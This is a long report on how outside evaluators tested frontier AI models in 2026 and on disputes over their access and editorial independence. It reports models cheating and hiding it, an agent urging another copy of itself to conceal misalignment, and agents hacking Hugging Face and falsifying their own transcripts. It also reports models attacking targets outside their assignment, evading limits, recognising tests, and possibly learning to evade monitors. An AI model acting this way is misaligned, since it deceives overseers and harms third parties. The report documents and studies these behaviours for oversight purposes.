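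METR mainly tested what the model could do, because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI detected this and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning traces.

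The inference has a weakness, since a monitor that catches clumsy misconduct may still miss careful misconduct. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about its test environment. METR wrote that traditional pre-release tests cannot establish whether a model is behaving better or has become better at hiding misconduct, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell.

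### Objections to the time horizon itself

Critics had doubted METR's measure before cheating disrupted it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and a single mistake is penalized in only a few. When METR rated its tasks for "messiness" in its 2025 paper, no model solved more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

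He also objects to the human times behind the scale, which METR calls baselines. Of the original 170 tasks, 97 came from HCAST, including nearly all those between one minute and five hours long. METR used 286 successful attempts by people on those 97 tasks, about three per task. It recruited the workers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that three people from one network cannot represent software engineers in general. He adds that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work.

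METR's bonuses for speed reduce the payment problem. According to Witkin, the fastest worker on each task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for that task. At $100 an hour, a worker who spent an extra hour on a task that takes four hours on average would earn another $100 but could lose a $400 bonus. With about three people per task, each had a fair chance of winning it. The small and unrepresentative sample is a more serious problem.

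If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too long by that factor. A horizon reported as four hours might really be two, but the growth rate would not change. That rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. This is possible because METR counts only successful attempts, so the average leaves out people who give up on hard tasks, which may make those tasks look shorter than they are.

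Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify have public solutions. Models may have seen these solutions in training, which would raise scores on some tasks but not others and could affect the trend.

METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because its workers, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, lack the background knowledge that professionals have in their own jobs. It has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The long tasks METR has added since Witkin's count extend its scale but are no more like ordinary work.

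### Comparing costs instead of task lengths

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget above which people can achieve the same improvement more cheaply than AI. An agent often makes quick, cheap gains and then stalls, while people keep making progress as spending rises.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

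METR then gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but after careful checks METR found that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. People would have achieved about 4% for $10,000, at $2,500 for each 1%. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

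This measure avoids some problems of the time horizon. METR doesn't need to find ever longer tasks, since a better model can gain more on the same one, and it doesn't have to reduce each run to a pass or a fail. But the measure covers a single contest, and the human cost is very uncertain. If a 1% gain really costs people $5,000, the same agents would have longer horizons. METR still faced the wider problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

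### The UK institute's cyber tests

UK AISI reached a similar limit in hacking tests. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, it judged that Claude Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had access to the network. If all three models can pass a test, it cannot rank them. Anthropic's own tests of finding and exploiting software flaws did separate them, with Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 on a two-hour budget but behind it on a six-hour one. thezvi does not put Opus 5 in the same class as the Mythos models, though he sees how the institute's tests led it to judge them similar.

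UK AISI measured what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did without being asked. It tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and published the results on September 28, after OpenAI had begun to release the model. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is informative even without a scale of difficulty, provided that the two models recognised the simulation about equally often.

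### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation the same day. METR had API access to the model for 10 business days, half the 20 days in the EU's code of practice. It tested the model on five tasks instead of its full set of 228. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, and another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

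METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. These questions address the danger more directly than a time horizon does, but five tasks provide little evidence for answering them. METR called its evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

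Anthropic wrote in the system card that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is accurate only in a limited sense, because METR had not set out to test that threshold. A reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could easily take it as outside confirmation.

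METR's published text is the same as the card's, so it offers little independent check on the card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this at the top of its summary, where it also said that Anthropic had not paid for the work. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also needed the developer's approval, but METR wrote it separately from that model's system card.

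Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says that the evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. It also reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores so far on Anthropic's own automated alignment tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that every attempt was minor and that the model had reported each one. It also acknowledged that current evaluations cannot find every possible failure before release.

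METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean either that a model is safer or that it is better at avoiding detection. Attempts that the model reports are easy to count, but Anthropic's monitoring has to catch any that it conceals. METR left alignment out of its assessment of Opus 5.5, so its summary does not help readers tell which explanation applies.

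## The dispute over who controls a report's text, August to October 2026

On August 26, 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a report on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI had let the researchers work on its premises and could remove any non-public information from their text. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom than this. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

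### The Hugging Face investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms and timetable of their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood, took part under a contract with METR. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

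The team expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The agents had communicated through an improvised message board, so the researchers needed transcripts from as many of the board's users as possible.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the team could say |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions, partly because the full message board data arrived late on the last day |
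| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | The transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The transcripts held a little over 90% of the activity on the board |

The researchers discovered the gap on their second visit, when they took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written the 15 about the attack. They found three, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the team had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to an agent in their set.

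One of the main findings also came from the third visit, so a report based on the two planned days would have left it out. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, making the record show a different command or result from the real one. The team found successful falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and every case it saw was a small experiment.

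OpenAI did not provide the fuller data at first. On August 3 the team proposed a broader collection, but said it would go ahead without one if it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the collection would take substantial extra time. In their next draft, the researchers warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then collected a more complete set and invited them back. The freedom to describe what was missing seems to have given the researchers some bargaining power, although a company that preferred a visible gap to a fuller report could have published the warning.

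Even on the third visit, the researchers had less access than METR had asked for in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the team could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

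Because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, the team also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Agents running on the model read most of the material and picked out passages for people to check. The same model had powered the agents in 122 of the transcripts under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that they would have had difficulty telling if GPT-5.6 was misleading them.

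### What OpenAI removed and what the authors changed

OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the scope and general terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The researchers state on the first page that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The most visible cut was to quotations from the agents' reasoning traces. The authors' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The authors paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In one paraphrase, an agent celebrates intercepting a command, and a footnote warns that the authors may have misunderstood its plan. Outside readers can't check the paraphrase against the agent's words, which OpenAI kept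 private. The authors left out another passage, about whether a falsified record could fool the scoring system, because it was not one of the 30 and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

Another redaction affects the evidence that the data were nearly complete. Some transcripts had lost activity when an agent's computing environment reset. The team calculated a loss of 7.5%, decided this was too high, and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the method for estimating how long each gap lasted and the reasons for lowering the figure. The message-tracing test also supports the lower estimate, but readers cannot repeat the redacted part of the calculation. OpenAI also removed some details of the transcripts' length and parts of some agents' names.

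Besides redacting text, OpenAI sent comments or edits on August 2, 12, 20 and 24. In response, the authors made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. By contrast, when OpenAI approved METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, METR said it had changed neither the report's conclusions nor its tone.

METR needs good working relationships with companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They write in a footnote that these considerations also "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

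The authors do not identify which passages their wish for future invitations affected. It probably did not produce the counts of agents and messages or the descriptions of the attack, because these embarrass OpenAI. It is more likely to have affected the choice of words, the order of the findings and the praise for OpenAI. The authors call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thank the company for its openness. Readers cannot know whether they would have praised the exercise so warmly if they had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again.

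OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It was 37 pages long and the independent report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read several drafts of the researchers' report and drew on their work for its own. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not include checking its claims.

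A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed only OpenAI, for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets in plane crash investigations. Failing that, the commenter suggested that legislators consider making companies submit to investigations of sufficiently severe incidents. The Board does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash, so its investigators have less reason to worry about whether they will be invited back.

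### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as one reason. His first proposal, which Anthropic adopted without waiting for others, was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its internal systems.

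According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), these evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and could talk to employees directly. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would also report incidents and help assess both a model's training and the finished product.

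This would provide much of what METR lacked at OpenAI in August. Embedded evaluators could see a problem develop, whereas Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct one from records afterward, when the main model was already unavailable to them.

Amodei also promised that evaluators could publish their findings "without editorial control" by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information but not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information. It also proposed that developers and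 assessors agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

Neither promise settles who decides what counts as sensitive. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a company that could redact any non-public information, as OpenAI could in August, could remove the evidence for a finding and leave the finding itself. For example, if an evaluator concluded that a company's monitoring misses a certain kind of misconduct, the company could remove the examples, the miss rate and the description of the monitor, and outsiders could not judge the conclusion. A ban on redacting unfavourable findings helps only if the evaluator can also say what evidence is missing and why it matters.

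METR's summary of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had edited, appeared ten days after the essay. This did not break Amodei's promise, which concerned embedded evaluators, because METR had tested the model from outside. But Anthropic was still using a much weaker form of independence for its latest release.

### Reuters' account of the negotiations

In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might take know-how to rivals. As recently as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

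Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that developers already use with some evaluation firms. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. The clause was not a new demand, since OpenAI had published similar extracts in November 2025. But in the same month that evaluators were negotiating, it was hard to reconcile with a promise of publication without editorial control, unless the contract also defined "confidential" narrowly.

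Anthropic answered that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked and established a relationship with the company. This reply confirms that Anthropic wanted approval over some evaluators' reports. Amodei's promise in September, as the press reported it, made no exception for new firms.

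New firms may well make more mistakes about a model and about what is safe to reveal. A right to comment would deal with errors about the model, and a right to redact sensitive details would deal with unsafe disclosures. A right of approval also lets the AI company stop an accurate report. That power would matter most for firms with little reputation, which have the least power to object.

OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In November 2025, it had described a broader practice of reviewing and approving publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Either OpenAI had narrowed its terms since then or its reply described only part of them. The August report fits the newer description fairly well,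 since it includes a statement about redactions, but its authors also changed its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

The talks covered two other measures against leaks. Under one, laboratory employees would watch embedded teams as they worked. This could make staff less willing to speak frankly, weakening one of the main advantages of working inside a company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it could contact employees privately. The other measure would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May had covered four companies together, and Business Standard relays a report that METR had about 35 employees. Under this rule, METR would have to divide its small staff among companies and would find it harder to compare them.

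Companies have real secrets to protect, but Reuters' sources said that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. The resets in the Hugging Face transcripts are an example. OpenAI treated details of its testing system as secret, but the researchers needed them to show how complete their data were.

The agreements that followed defined this line more precisely. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic could ask METR to obscure only predefined kinds of information. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quoted Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI could not request a redaction simply because a finding was unfavourable.

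### The evaluators' open letter

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI laboratories and protection from retaliation.

Companies had already accepted the first two conditions in general terms, so the dispute over those was about details. Protection from retaliation was a different matter, because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, which breaks no contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". The footnote in the Hugging Face report describes this from an evaluator's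 side. Wijk and colleagues mention no threat from OpenAI, but they softened some choices because of what companies might do in future. A clause that forbids retaliation would not remove that worry unless the evaluator also had a right to return.

The letter also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Accenture did not meet the letter's condition, because the two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 that included a joint business group. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency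 are critical.

Because of its size, Accenture can lose one evaluation contract without much harm, while a small nonprofit that only tests frontier models has no other work to fall back on. But Accenture could also lose the joint business, and people outside the company cannot tell how much that is worth to it.

The one-page White House accord of September 29 lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work, who should choose them or what they may publish.

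### Who selects and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and in September it was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the company sets the terms under both arrangements. An evaluator paid by the company has a conflict of interest. The company can still restrict what an unpaid evaluator reports, and it has no particular incentive to grant one access.

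Kalkar and colleagues also warn that embedding may make evaluation on a company's terms seem normal. They are concerned that an evaluator working inside a developer tends to answer the developer's questions, while a hospital or an employer that uses the model may need different tests and rarely gets the information to run them. Chowdhury and her co-authors come from organisations that work on AI evaluation and might gain from a wider market for it, which is a reason to read their institutional proposals with some care. Their description of who controls access, however, agrees with the evaluators' own accounts.

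Some legislators have started to require outside evaluation rather than let companies decide whether to invite an evaluator. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. A California law passed in September lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. A bill in the US Congress would require an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Department of Commerce licenses. Licensing does not make an evaluator independent if the company can still choose which licensed firm to pay.

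METR's refusal of payment avoids the most direct conflict of interest. Business Standard reports that METR had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not appear to need the companies' money. In the Hugging Face investigation, the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, less than 0.6% of that sum. METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts, the unusually high usage limits or the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber classifiers, which the team described as crucial.

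METR's founder previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR says on its website that it has also advised developers on their frontier safety policies, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release or needs stronger protection. An adviser may find it harder to conclude that a policy it helped to shape is inadequate, but an organisation that knows how these policies work is better able to notice when a company departs from one.

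Personal ties became part of the argument in September, after Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, repeats claims from the *New York Post*. Paul Christiano, who led the nonprofit that METR grew out of, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and shared a house with him. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had close ties to effective altruism as a student. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two organisations linked to the movement, works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

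The Blaze concludes that METR is less independent than Anthropic suggests, but it does not identify any finding that METR changed or suppressed. Of the ties it criticizes, friendship with Anthropic's leaders might make METR too lenient, while a shared belief that AI is very dangerous, which The Blaze considers a "manufactured" concern, might make it too alarmed. Such ties are a good reason for an evaluator to disclose its relationships and for others to repeat its work, but they are weak evidence about any particular report.

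METR's published record gives some evidence against the charge of leniency. In May, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. However, the published record would not include any review that a company had vetoed.

### The case for imperfect access

If METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, it is fair to ask whether it can check them at all. The answer depends partly on what a reader would know without METR. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance a company has a serious hidden problem. A fully independent evaluator would find and report such a problem 90% of the time. A dependent evaluator, with less access and more reason to be tactful, would report it 60% of the time. Neither would report a problem that doesn't exist.

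| What the reader has | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|
| No outside report | 20% |
| A clean report from the dependent evaluator | 9% |
| A clean report from the independent evaluator | 2% |
| A report of a problem from either | 100% |

The dependent evaluator is better than none. Its warnings are as credible as the independent evaluator's, and its clean report still lowers the estimated risk by more than half. But readers who mistake it for the independent one would put the risk at 2% instead of 9%, and would trust the company more than the evidence supports. An evaluator can make this mistake less likely by disclosing its terms in enough detail for readers to give its clean report less weight.

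The Hugging Face report did well by this standard. The authors described what their questions did not cover, how much data they lacked at each stage and how OpenAI's comments had affected the text. They also admitted a motive that most organisations would have kept to themselves. Nobody else outside OpenAI had seen the transcripts, so without these researchers the public would have had only the company's account of how its agents reasoned.

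The calculation leaves out what might happen if evaluators refused restrictive terms. If METR had turned OpenAI down in July, OpenAI might have offered better terms, legislators might have felt more pressure to require an investigation, or OpenAI might have published only its own report. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Anthropic released the model anyway, which suggests that one evaluator's refusal has little effect. The open letter was a better attempt at bargaining, because more than 200 researchers signed it, and a company can replace one evaluator more easily than it can find credible ones who reject the letter's conditions.

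## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, October to December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outsiders with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and access to its internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, on quite different terms from Anthropic's.

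### The case for working inside a developer

Apollo Research warned in September that a test of the final checkpoint misses earlier problems, which is a reason to let outsiders follow a model through training and internal use.

A test of the finished model may also fail to show whether a problem was solved or hidden. Suppose a monitor catches a model cheating in 5% of its attempts at training tasks. The developer penalises the flagged attempts, and a month later the monitor flags only 0.1%. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. An evaluator with only the finished model sees little cheating either way. An evaluator with the training records can check whether the model's scores on the affected tasks fell when the flags did. If the scores stayed high and the model had not become better at doing the tasks honestly, hidden cheating is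 the more likely explanation.

Apollo had a related problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, when the model recognised that it was being tested in so many tests that Apollo gave no assessment. In May, Apollo Research (2026) cited such evaluation awareness as a reason to give evaluators deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

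Apollo argues for outside review because understanding how scheming emerges probably takes expertise that building models does not, and companies have little commercial reason to develop it. It accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider can. An evaluator can build that expertise once and use it at several companies, but Apollo says this works only if outside reviews of training runs become normal, since one cooperative developer is not enough. An outsider can also read sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more believable without revealing its secrets. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in making this argument. Readers who see only a conclusion must also trust the evaluator, as they had to in November with METR's study of Anthropic.

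### Why access may not produce evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published twelve days after the September promises, states the main objection in its title and asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The Hugging Face investigation shows the difficulty. The researchers first received transcripts that covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and later had to hand much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, as writing that the agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

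Evaluation methods are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, says that each step from a single model to a whole system to many agents working together adds sources of variation to the result. An embedded evaluator is likely to study the largest and least predictable of these setups.

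Embedding is most useful for questions that evaluators can answer from records. With the right files, and without new testing methods, an evaluator can establish whether a monitor was running, whether training penalised suspicious reasoning, and how many incidents the staff logged. Those files help only indirectly in predicting whether the next model will misbehave.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

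| Tier | Evaluator | What it sees | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic |
| Second | None named | More information | Nobody, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Nobody, though Anthropic can require redactions |

Evaluators in the second and third tiers can publicly challenge the redactions. SecureBio, which is in the first tier, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. It described its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's AI business Faculty, as early-stage, with less access and weaker publication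 rights than METR has. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

The six METR staff members have access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design may partly determine how much it can reason outside its written trace.

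METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that the two defined beforehand. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. This lets METR warn readers when a redaction has weakened the evidence, and it makes self-serving redactions more embarrassing, but readers can't judge a dispute for themselves because they can't see the redacted text.

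Anthropic also set out four conditions for outside evaluation of frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test is failing, for example because the model is pretending to share its developers' aims. They also need financial and operational independence, enough access to see how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic's first tier fails the last condition, because SecureBio must get approval before publishing. Accenture's existing business with Anthropic also makes the independence condition hard to meet. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which gives Accenture more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

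Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends largely on the redaction categories, which determine how far "no veto" extends. A category such as "details of unreleased training methods" would cover little of what METR learns, while "information useful to competitors" could cover most of it.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposal for assessing developers. It asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. On its website, METR divides these assessments into three kinds. An alignment assessment covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. A control assessment examines whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected.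 The third kind measures how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR published an assessment of the third kind on November 5. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, interviewing researchers and studying data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. Their central finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

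METR based its main estimate on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such an index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did at the earlier pace, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

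METR gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for its overall conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Benchmark tasks are easy to check, and progress on them may be faster than progress on real work. The earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR thought its figure could instead be too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

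The cause of the acceleration matters more for safety than its speed. METR was confident that the cause was not simply faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR was told that researchers were still mostly using the models as assistants, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

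Anthropic's employees reported much bigger gains. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. A standard formula shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

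$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If AI made half of the work go 12 times as fast, the work as a whole would go only about 1.85 times as fast. The employees' figure and METR's could therefore both be right, though METR did not derive its estimate this way.

### What the study added to Anthropic's own account

Anthropic had already published speedup figures in its system cards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

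The public learned of three internal models, with training runs that finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Mowshowitz considers these the most informative part of the data. With them included, the data no longer support the argument that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's short evaluation of Opus 5.5, published halfway through this study, could not have shown this because it covered only one model and five tasks.

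The study also reopened a question that Anthropic had answered in September, when it wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her own reading of the study and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate of the total speedup is a little under two, and the part due to AI is smaller still, but its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well above two. The study therefore does little to settle whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at double.

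### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

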